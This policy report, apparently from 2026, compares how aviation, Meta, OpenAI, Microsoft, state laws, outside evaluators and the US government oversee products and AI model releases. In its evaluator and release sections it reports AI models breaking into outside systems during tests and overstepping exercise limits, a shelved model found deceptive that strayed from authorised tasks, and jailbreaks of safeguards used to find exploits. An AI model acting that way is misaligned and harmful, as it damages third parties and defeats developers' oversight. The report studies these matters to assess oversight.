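A commentary in Fortune (2026) contrasts AI companies, which decide for themselves whether their models have passed, with Boeing, which can't clear its own planes. Boeing does legally need the FAA's approval, but the FAA has long let selected Boeing employees make many of the technical findings on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees, who numbered about 1,500, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised them. This arrangement answers the complaint that officials are ignorant, because the people who built a plane know the most about it, and it spares the company a long wait.

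Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. During those five years Boeing added software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing later made the software more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The software relied on a single sensor, and the FAA specialists who had examined the early version did not get a full account of the later one. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

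Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about problems and had not told the agency. In an internal survey from 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the plane three days after the second crash, later than most other countries did, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

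Of the six claims, this case most strongly supports the claim of capture. It also supports the claim of ignorance, because the officials depended on Boeing for what they knew. Five years of review did not catch the fault, and a shorter review would not have helped. The case is a problem for proposals to reduce delay by having the company do more of the checking.

But one famous disaster can't show how often delegation fails. The FAA delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. Large American airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the company employees who act for it, and barred their managers from interfering.

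### Meta's Oversight Board

Technology companies have also set up committees to check themselves. The best documented is the Oversight Board, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced after a series of scandals in the 2010s. It consists of 20 experts from around the world (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up or comes down. The board also recommends policy changes, which Meta must respond to but may refuse.

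Meta's Oversight Board took its first cases in December 2020. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, a review of the board's first five years, counts more than 200 published decisions, or about 40 a year for a company with billions of users. A decision could take most of a year, even when a post had credibly incited political violence. Paolo Carozza, one of the board's chairs, told Platformer that it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts mattered much in themselves.

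The recommendations probably matter more. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, two of the board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), put the share that Meta adopted at roughly 75 per cent. This is the board's own count and includes partial adoption, and a board may learn to recommend what the company is willing to do. Still, some changes were real improvements, such as Meta now telling users which rule a removed post broke.

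The board has been much weaker on decisions that Meta did not bring to it. In January 2025 the company loosened its hate speech rules without warning the board, which responded by welcoming Meta's plan to revise its fact-checking. The board said nothing publicly when reporters revealed that Meta's policies had allowed its chatbots to engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. Carozza conceded to Platformer that acting like a court, which waits for cases, had constrained the board. But in October 2026 the board's chairs issued a statement on elections outside any case, after Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account.

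Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the board since its creation, suspects that money explains some of the silence. She told Platformer that members get "a very nice paycheck" and would rather keep it. She gave the board a C but said she would still have created it. The legal article *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* is more positive. It compares the board to international human rights tribunals and argues that design features its critics dislike have helped it expand its authority.

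Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can contribute less in the future. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta reduced the board's funding in 2026, signalled further cuts for the next two years, said it might stop after 2028, and was referring fewer cases. Carozza later announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the company had committed enough to keep the board running through 2028. Quartz reported that the board had by then received only half of the smaller sum for 2028.

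Several members now offer the board's experience to AI companies. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her time there to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. In her earlier *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she criticised the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms for members, standards that the company can't change at its convenience, and published reasons for every decision. These are sensible answers to problems the members faced on the board. The members also have a stake in the subject, because the board has sought work with AI companies, which Meta has not yet moved to allow.

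A board of this kind would suit some AI decisions better than others. Meta can restore a wrongly removed post months later, and an AI company can likewise reinstate a wrongly banned user. But a ruling that arrives eight months after a company publishes a model's weights would be useless.

### OpenAI: the power to dismiss and the power to delay

OpenAI's board had far more power than Meta's. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company, and its six directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November the board removed Sam Altman, who was both chief executive and a director, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

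*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review found the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence on whether a board could hold back a dangerous model, though it is often described as a defeat for AI safety. It does show that a legal power may be useless when the people a company depends on can take their work and money elsewhere. The directors acted quickly, but they gave the public and the staff very little explanation, which can't have helped them win support.

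In 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee with a narrower power. At first the committee made recommendations, and Altman was a member. He left that September, and the committee gained the power to delay a launch, according to Fortune (2024). The members OpenAI named were Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora and a member of the 2023 board; the retired general Paul Nakasone; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Kolter has said that they look at much more than catastrophic risks, including harm a chatbot might do to its users' mental health, Fortune (2025) reported.

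The committee's power became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business and signed an agreement with California's attorney general. The committee may now halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The committee has to notice a problem and step in, and much of what it knows comes from briefings by the company's leaders.

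Many directors of the nonprofit also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". To reduce that temptation, Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, is also not a member of the commercial board, but he observes its meetings without a vote.

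Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has changed anything. Kolter has declined to say whether it ever blocked a release, according to Tech Now's *Who Is Zico Kolter*. Even a record of no blocked releases would be hard to interpret. If one launch in ten has a serious flaw and a diligent committee catches half of those flaws, it would stop one launch in twenty and have about a 60 per cent chance of stopping none of the next ten. A committee that approved every release without reading the papers would also have stopped none. OpenAI could make it easier to tell a diligent committee from a negligent one, without revealing any secrets, by publishing how many releases the committee had reviewed, delayed or sent back for changes.

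Anthropic has chosen a different arrangement, which came under scrutiny when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. A trust of up to five trustees, who have no financial stake, can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. The founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the other three. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to refer a dangerous release to the board. Without such a rule, the directors could learn of a risky launch only afterwards, and the trust's majority on the board would be of little use. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative" but complain that its governing agreement is secret and that its trustees serve for only a year at a time.

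### Microsoft's routine review

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) argues that teams inside AI companies meant to serve the public will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme is a useful test of this claim because it has almost no independence but reviews many cases.

Microsoft employees must report a project to the programme if it could seriously affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure people, or restrict human rights. Specialists in the company's Office of Responsible AI then advise the team and set conditions. In its first transparency report, published in 2024, Microsoft counted more than 900 submissions since 2019. About 300 of them came in 2023, around seven times the number of cases Meta's Oversight Board decides in a year.

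Microsoft has declined to build certain applications after review, as Biometric Update reported in *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Microsoft's own example is a California police department's request for live facial recognition in body cameras and patrol cars. More often, the review seems to change a product that then goes on sale. Microsoft has published the example of a memory feature, which developers took through the review to meet its privacy and security standards.

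The numbers suggest that review doesn't have to paralyse a large company if the reviewers work alongside the developers. They are much weaker evidence that the decisions are good, because Microsoft chooses which examples to publish and the number of submissions doesn't show how many were refused. The review also began with particular uses of AI, such as policing, where reviewers can describe who is likely to be harmed. Microsoft has a separate framework for frontier models, which have no single use to examine. According to its filing with the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company promises under that framework to pause development if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. IT Brief UK reported that in 2026 Microsoft also began to move from a single review before release towards checks throughout a product's life, because AI agents can become riskier as they interact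 with other systems.

### Independence, information and the power to stop

| Overseer | Independence | Main source of information | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA committee | Scientists, later joined by others; advised the agency that paid for the research | Researchers' plans and NIH experiments | Federal grants, through the NIH director |
| Research ethics board | Mostly the institution's own people, with at least one outsider | The researcher's written plan | A study, before it starts |
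| FAA, for the 737 MAX | Officials who relied on Boeing's employees | Boeing | Certification and flights |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Outside experts; Meta decides how much to pay in | Appeals from users and referrals from Meta | Meta's decision on a single post |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Nonprofit directors, including the chief executive | The company's executives | The chief executive's employment |
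| OpenAI's safety committee | Nonprofit directors, many of whom may also sit on the commercial board | Briefings from company leaders | Any model release |
| Microsoft's review | Company employees | Projects that staff report | A product or sale, if management agrees |

The committees' formal powers explain little of what happened. The DNA committee could only advise, yet university scientists generally obeyed its rules. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, but most of them lost their seats after doing so. Money accounts for some of the difference. NIH funded the scientists whom its committee oversaw. Meta, by contrast, funds the board that oversees it, and OpenAI's directors depended on staff and investors who preferred Altman. An AI committee would have more influence if the developer needed something from it, such as a certificate that insurers or government buyers required.

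Nearly all of these overseers also got most of their information from the people they oversaw. But NIH ran its own experiment on mice, and the result helped to justify looser rules. FAA analysts made their own estimate of the danger after the first crash, though their agency did not act on it firmly enough. Neither approach required a large staff. A committee at an AI company could do something similar if it had a small budget to commission tests that the developer had not chosen and the right to question engineers without their managers present.

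The delays that critics complain of were worst where many boards reviewed the same harmless study and where there was no procedure for changing the rules. The problem with committees inside AI companies is instead that outsiders can't see whether they do anything. The board committees that developers have promised for January 2027 will be just as hard to judge unless they publish a record of their decisions.

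## Observation of AI oversight: transparency laws and outside evaluators

Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to disclose some of their own reviewers' findings, and several companies have let outside evaluators check those findings. These arrangements don't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, so they provide no evidence of what a licence would do. But they apply to frontier AI itself rather than to drugs, factories or aeroplanes. The record is short and covers a handful of companies, most of which chose their own evaluators.

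### California's first year

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest companies the law counts as large, which have just over $500 million in revenue. The sum would be negligible for OpenAI or Anthropic, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

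*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies know most about the technology, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives officials some means of checking. The report treats some basic choices as still open ten months after the duties began, including how detailed a safety framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluators and enough information on serious incidents.

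Outsiders can't yet tell how well companies have complied. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027. Governments and companies are hiring from the same small group of experts. Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie report's writers, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another of its writers has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has gone to OpenAI.

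The law's main weakness is that it punishes a company for breaking its own safety framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older, better-known safety policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the newer document is weaker and contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and replied that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Calvin's complaint and Amodei's reply can both be true, and the exchange gives some support to the claim of futility.

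New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess developers. Illinois added yearly independent audits in July 2026. Both laws are too new to have much of a record. So far, they support only a small part of President Trump's complaint about complying with many states' laws at once. A developer can meet both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one, though conflicting definitions of an incident would be harder to reconcile.

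In September 2026 California "registered the inspectors", as Gadinis put it, and he asked what they were supposed to inspect against. Registration determines who may call themselves an auditor, but without a common standard, two registered auditors could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. Audits could therefore be arbitrary, although an arbitrary audit does much less damage than an arbitrary refusal of a licence.

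### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union chose heavier rules. Its AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" AI, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of the job and loan software were due to comply by 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and gave them until 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers of AI in regulated products now have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

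Critics can fairly call this a failure of planning. European legislators set the deadline before the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance had been written, and the standards were late. By contrast, the heart devices Stern studied moved through review faster after the FDA published what evidence it wanted. The same mistake would have been worse under a licensing law, because either every applicant would have had to wait or officials would have had to decide without criteria.

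But the duties never applied, so the postponement isn't evidence that they cost too much or don't work. It does show that a legislature can correct a mistake fairly quickly. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later, whereas the recombinant DNA committee's guidelines were first revised after thirty months. The amendment also tightened the Act in one respect, by banning apps that make fake nude images of people.

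Companies that prepared on time spent money that the delay saved their slower rivals, so they may be less punctual next time. European companies had also lobbied for a pause, so the delay could reflect industry influence, good sense or both. It bears only indirectly on frontier AI, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models are separate and began in August 2025.

### What outside evaluators found

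The claim that overseers are too ignorant is easiest to test on METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR published the study as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

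In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An official who only checked that Anthropic had filed a report would have missed these weaknesses in its evidence.

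Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, did a similar check for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, as Anthropic maintained, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't verify the evidence behind it. But the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

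METR's experts can therefore find faults, but they are running out of tests that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It concluded from the available evidence that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. When METR (2026) assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. The FAA depended on Boeing in much the same way, though METR also ran a few tests of its own.

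More skill would not fully solve the problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, partly because there are no agreed tests. She wants evaluators to investigate as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that others can judge both the company and the evaluator. This is a good objection to safety certificates, and it would apply equally to a licensing office that had to answer yes or no.

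Government testers have also found problems. Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch. According to Gadinis, it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, and published the result. This is evidence against the idea that officials cannot understand the technology.

The institute's tests also caused an incident. It asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected file from a simulated network, with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off and the internet deliberately connected. In nine of 43 attempts, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own account in August and no longer leaves the internet connected by default. A full assessment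 of whether oversight is worthwhile should include the risk that the overseer causes some damage.

Outside review can also help by making a company go through its records again. In July Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from seven months earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR had not yet reviewed anything, but without its request the fourth case might have gone unnoticed for longer.

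### Who decides what the public can read

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Both companies also pledged in that month's White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the access for a planned team of six from METR. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. These terms improve on those of the October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, though it didn't veto the review or remove anything from it.

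METR's longest published assessment shows how much a right to redact can matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said the material might help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, especially for anyone who worries about a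 race, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

The public still learned something from private access that it would not have learned otherwise. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the private version of the report put its central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold in a safety framework is of limited use if the company alone decides how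 to round the number.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' inner workings. The terms below come from OpenAI and the assessors. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results.

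| Assessor at OpenAI | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, testing whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning; a further test of its monitoring is planned | OpenAI may redact confidential material |
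| Transluce | Six weeks checking OpenAI's own tests of alignment | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and results on models used only internally stay private |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire will publish findings as the work goes on |

Apollo Research can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

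Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that this falls far short of what Altman promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the assessors can read the internal messages in which employees discuss their work, and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

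In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a harsher criticism. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

These are real conflicts of interest, but unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR took no payment from the company it assessed beyond free use of the models, and it has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic. Its record so far is evidence against the charge that it is captured. The need for access could still have some of the effect that fees had in Gujarat, because an evaluator who offends a company may lose access, and one who expects that may soften a report without anyone noticing.

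OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has depended heavily on briefings from the company's leaders, a weakness that one term of OpenAI's pilot with Transluce addresses. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises the committee Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including those on internal models. Transluce can also take disputes over access directly to the committee, which has the power to halt a release. Transluce has no such power itself, and OpenAI chose it as the assessor and approves the individual staff it sends.

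### What it costs in time and money

None of these laws or evaluators has made a developer wait for permission. Anthropic gave METR access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before releasing the model. The evaluation could run alongside the company's own preparations, and METR had no power to prolong it. If the launch had had to wait for the result, those two weeks would have taken up about 12 per cent of a four-month period at the frontier.

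Outside evaluators' reports can arrive too late to be useful. On 5 November, METR published its review of whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold. The review covered the models as of 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier, and Anthropic had since released Mythos 5.1. Findings from Apollo's four months at OpenAI may also arrive too late. An evaluator who stays inside a company can partly avoid this problem by warning managers immediately and publishing later.

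Even a fast check before release misses some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development.

The direct expense looks small. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work. Even if each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, the work would cost roughly $265,000, plus the time Anthropic's staff spent answering questions and removing secrets. When companies don't pay, donors or evaluators must cover some of this expense, and that arrangement may not last if every developer needs an evaluator.

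The effect on new companies is untested, since nearly all the companies involved are among the largest in the industry. SB 53 requires less of smaller developers, but a shortage of evaluators could hurt them. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if big customers began to demand independent assessments, a new company might struggle to find a qualified evaluator.

### When a company stops its own model

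The clearest case of review holding up a model came from inside a company. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of a model known as Astra after it crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in internal tests, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Eleven days later the company said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, the following week's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

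Internal review can stop a release, even at a company in a close race, which is at least some evidence against the view that companies always launch whatever they have built. The review doesn't have to take years, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The case is weaker evidence that companies can be left to decide alone. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. A harder test is a model that customers would love but that endangers other people. There is some evidence on this from 2025, when several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. But adding safeguards is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a launch. OpenAI also made its decision weeks after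 the Hugging Face affair, while the public and the government were watching closely, and nobody can say whether it would have done the same without that scrutiny. The company wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so outsiders can't check how close other models came to failing.

### Incidents that nobody counts

As with medicines, nobody can count the disasters that oversight prevented. Counts of smaller incidents exist but are easy to misread. Suppose a company has ten incidents in a year and finds 30 per cent of them, so it reports three. Evaluators then help it improve, and the next year it has five incidents but finds 80 per cent, so it reports four. Incidents have halved, yet critics could cite the rise in reports as proof that oversight is futile.

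SB 53 may even reward companies that search less thoroughly for incidents, because the 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January and came to light in August. However the law would have treated that case, a company that had searched less thoroughly would have had less to disclose.

There is also no good comparison group. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and Bengio and colleagues describe most such practices as voluntary. If those companies behaved well in 2026, the law might have caused it, or it might only have required what they were already doing. Officials could learn more from the first summary of incidents in 2027 if developers also had to state how much they had searched. A report of four break-ins is far more informative if it adds that they were found in 481 million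 transcripts.

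## The American government's control of model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government held back two model releases, one by order and one by request. No state law or outside evaluator had held back a release before. Congress had passed no licensing law, and no agency had published a standard that a model had to meet. These two cases are the closest the United States has come to trying out a licence for frontier AI. They can show how improvised approval worked, but not how an agency with a statute and a budget would have behaved, and much of the evidence is secret.

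### From a voluntary order to a recall

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order for voluntary reviews that disclaims licensing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on both models |
| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to a small group; some American organisations get Mythos 5 back |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
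| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 August | The White House says its review framework is finished but does not publish it |
| 29 September | Trump announces a voluntary accord with AI companies |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord |

The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by praising the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for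 up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. By its terms, this part of the order authorises no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, and the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as many people thought. It adds that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have a model to themselves. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner. Officials had reportedly planned a 90-day period and shortened it to reassure the industry.

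Ten days later the government used a much stronger power when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national. The two share the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against helping hackers, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The ban came after the government learned of this.

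Kahn (2026) reported that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern.

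Congress wrote the export control laws to govern who may receive sensitive goods and technology, not to decide whether an AI model is safe to sell. But the Commerce Department used them to require a licence for exporting the two models. When the department ended the controls on 30 June, it wrote in a letter that "a license is no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

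Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, officials approved customers case by case, using criteria that remained unclear. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared the model for a wide launch, which followed the next day.

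### How long the models waited

| Model | Unavailable to the public | Days | Compared with a 30-day review | Share of four months at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | 19 | 63% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | 13 | 43% | 11% |

Both waits were shorter than 30 days, far shorter than the years a medicine spends with its regulator. These two cases are evidence against the claim that approval must be slow.

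The figures leave out some of the burden. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the American government and others, so the 19 days were in addition to an earlier review. Fable had also been on sale for three days, and withdrawing a product after people have begun to rely on it does more damage than launching it late. The ban also took Mythos away from the organisations that were using it to find and repair security flaws. Some American organisations got it back after 14 days, but other partners had to wait longer.

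A covered model could also take longer under the order's procedure. If the government used its full 30 days and the trusted partners then had exclusive access for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6, the public would wait 43 days, or 36 per cent of a four-month period at the frontier. If 20 of those days overlapped with the company's own testing, the added delay would fall to 23 days, or 19 per cent.

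Uncertainty was probably worse for the companies than the delay. A developer that knows it will wait 30 days can plan its launch, sales and computing around the wait. On 12 June Anthropic couldn't tell its customers whether Fable would return in a week or a year.

### What the government feared

The administration had serious reasons to limit access to OpenAI's models, which were gaining hacking skills similar to those Mythos had shown in April. Officials hoped the limits would keep these skills from criminals and hostile states, Fortune (2026) reported. They also believed a staggered launch would let American intelligence agencies identify threats before foreign governments could use the model, according to TechSpot.

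Fable was a particular problem because only its safeguards separated it from Mythos. A complete bypass would have given hundreds of millions of people something close to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use. Anthropic also admitted that no safeguards could be perfect and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. When officials heard that researchers had got past Fable's safeguards within days of the launch, they had no agreed scale for judging how bad that was, and Anthropic says the industry didn't have one either.

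Suspending a model before investigating can be sensible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Fable would earn $3 billion, evenly spread, during four months at the frontier, so that 19 days offline cost Anthropic $475 million. Suppose also that a serious bypass would let attackers do $50 billion of damage, and that suspending the model would prevent all of it. Leaving aside the loss to users, the suspension is worthwhile if the chance that the bypass is serious exceeds about 1 per cent. An official who had just read the Amazon report could reasonably have thought the chance was higher.

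The length of the suspension is harder to justify. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had found that other public models could discover the same vulnerabilities. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, so the government was right not to take its word for it, but an expert team could have repeated the comparison quickly. In the invented example, a two-day suspension would cost $50 million, and a risk of 0.1 per cent would justify it. An overseer that can check a claim in two days can therefore justify suspensions over smaller risks than one that needs nineteen.

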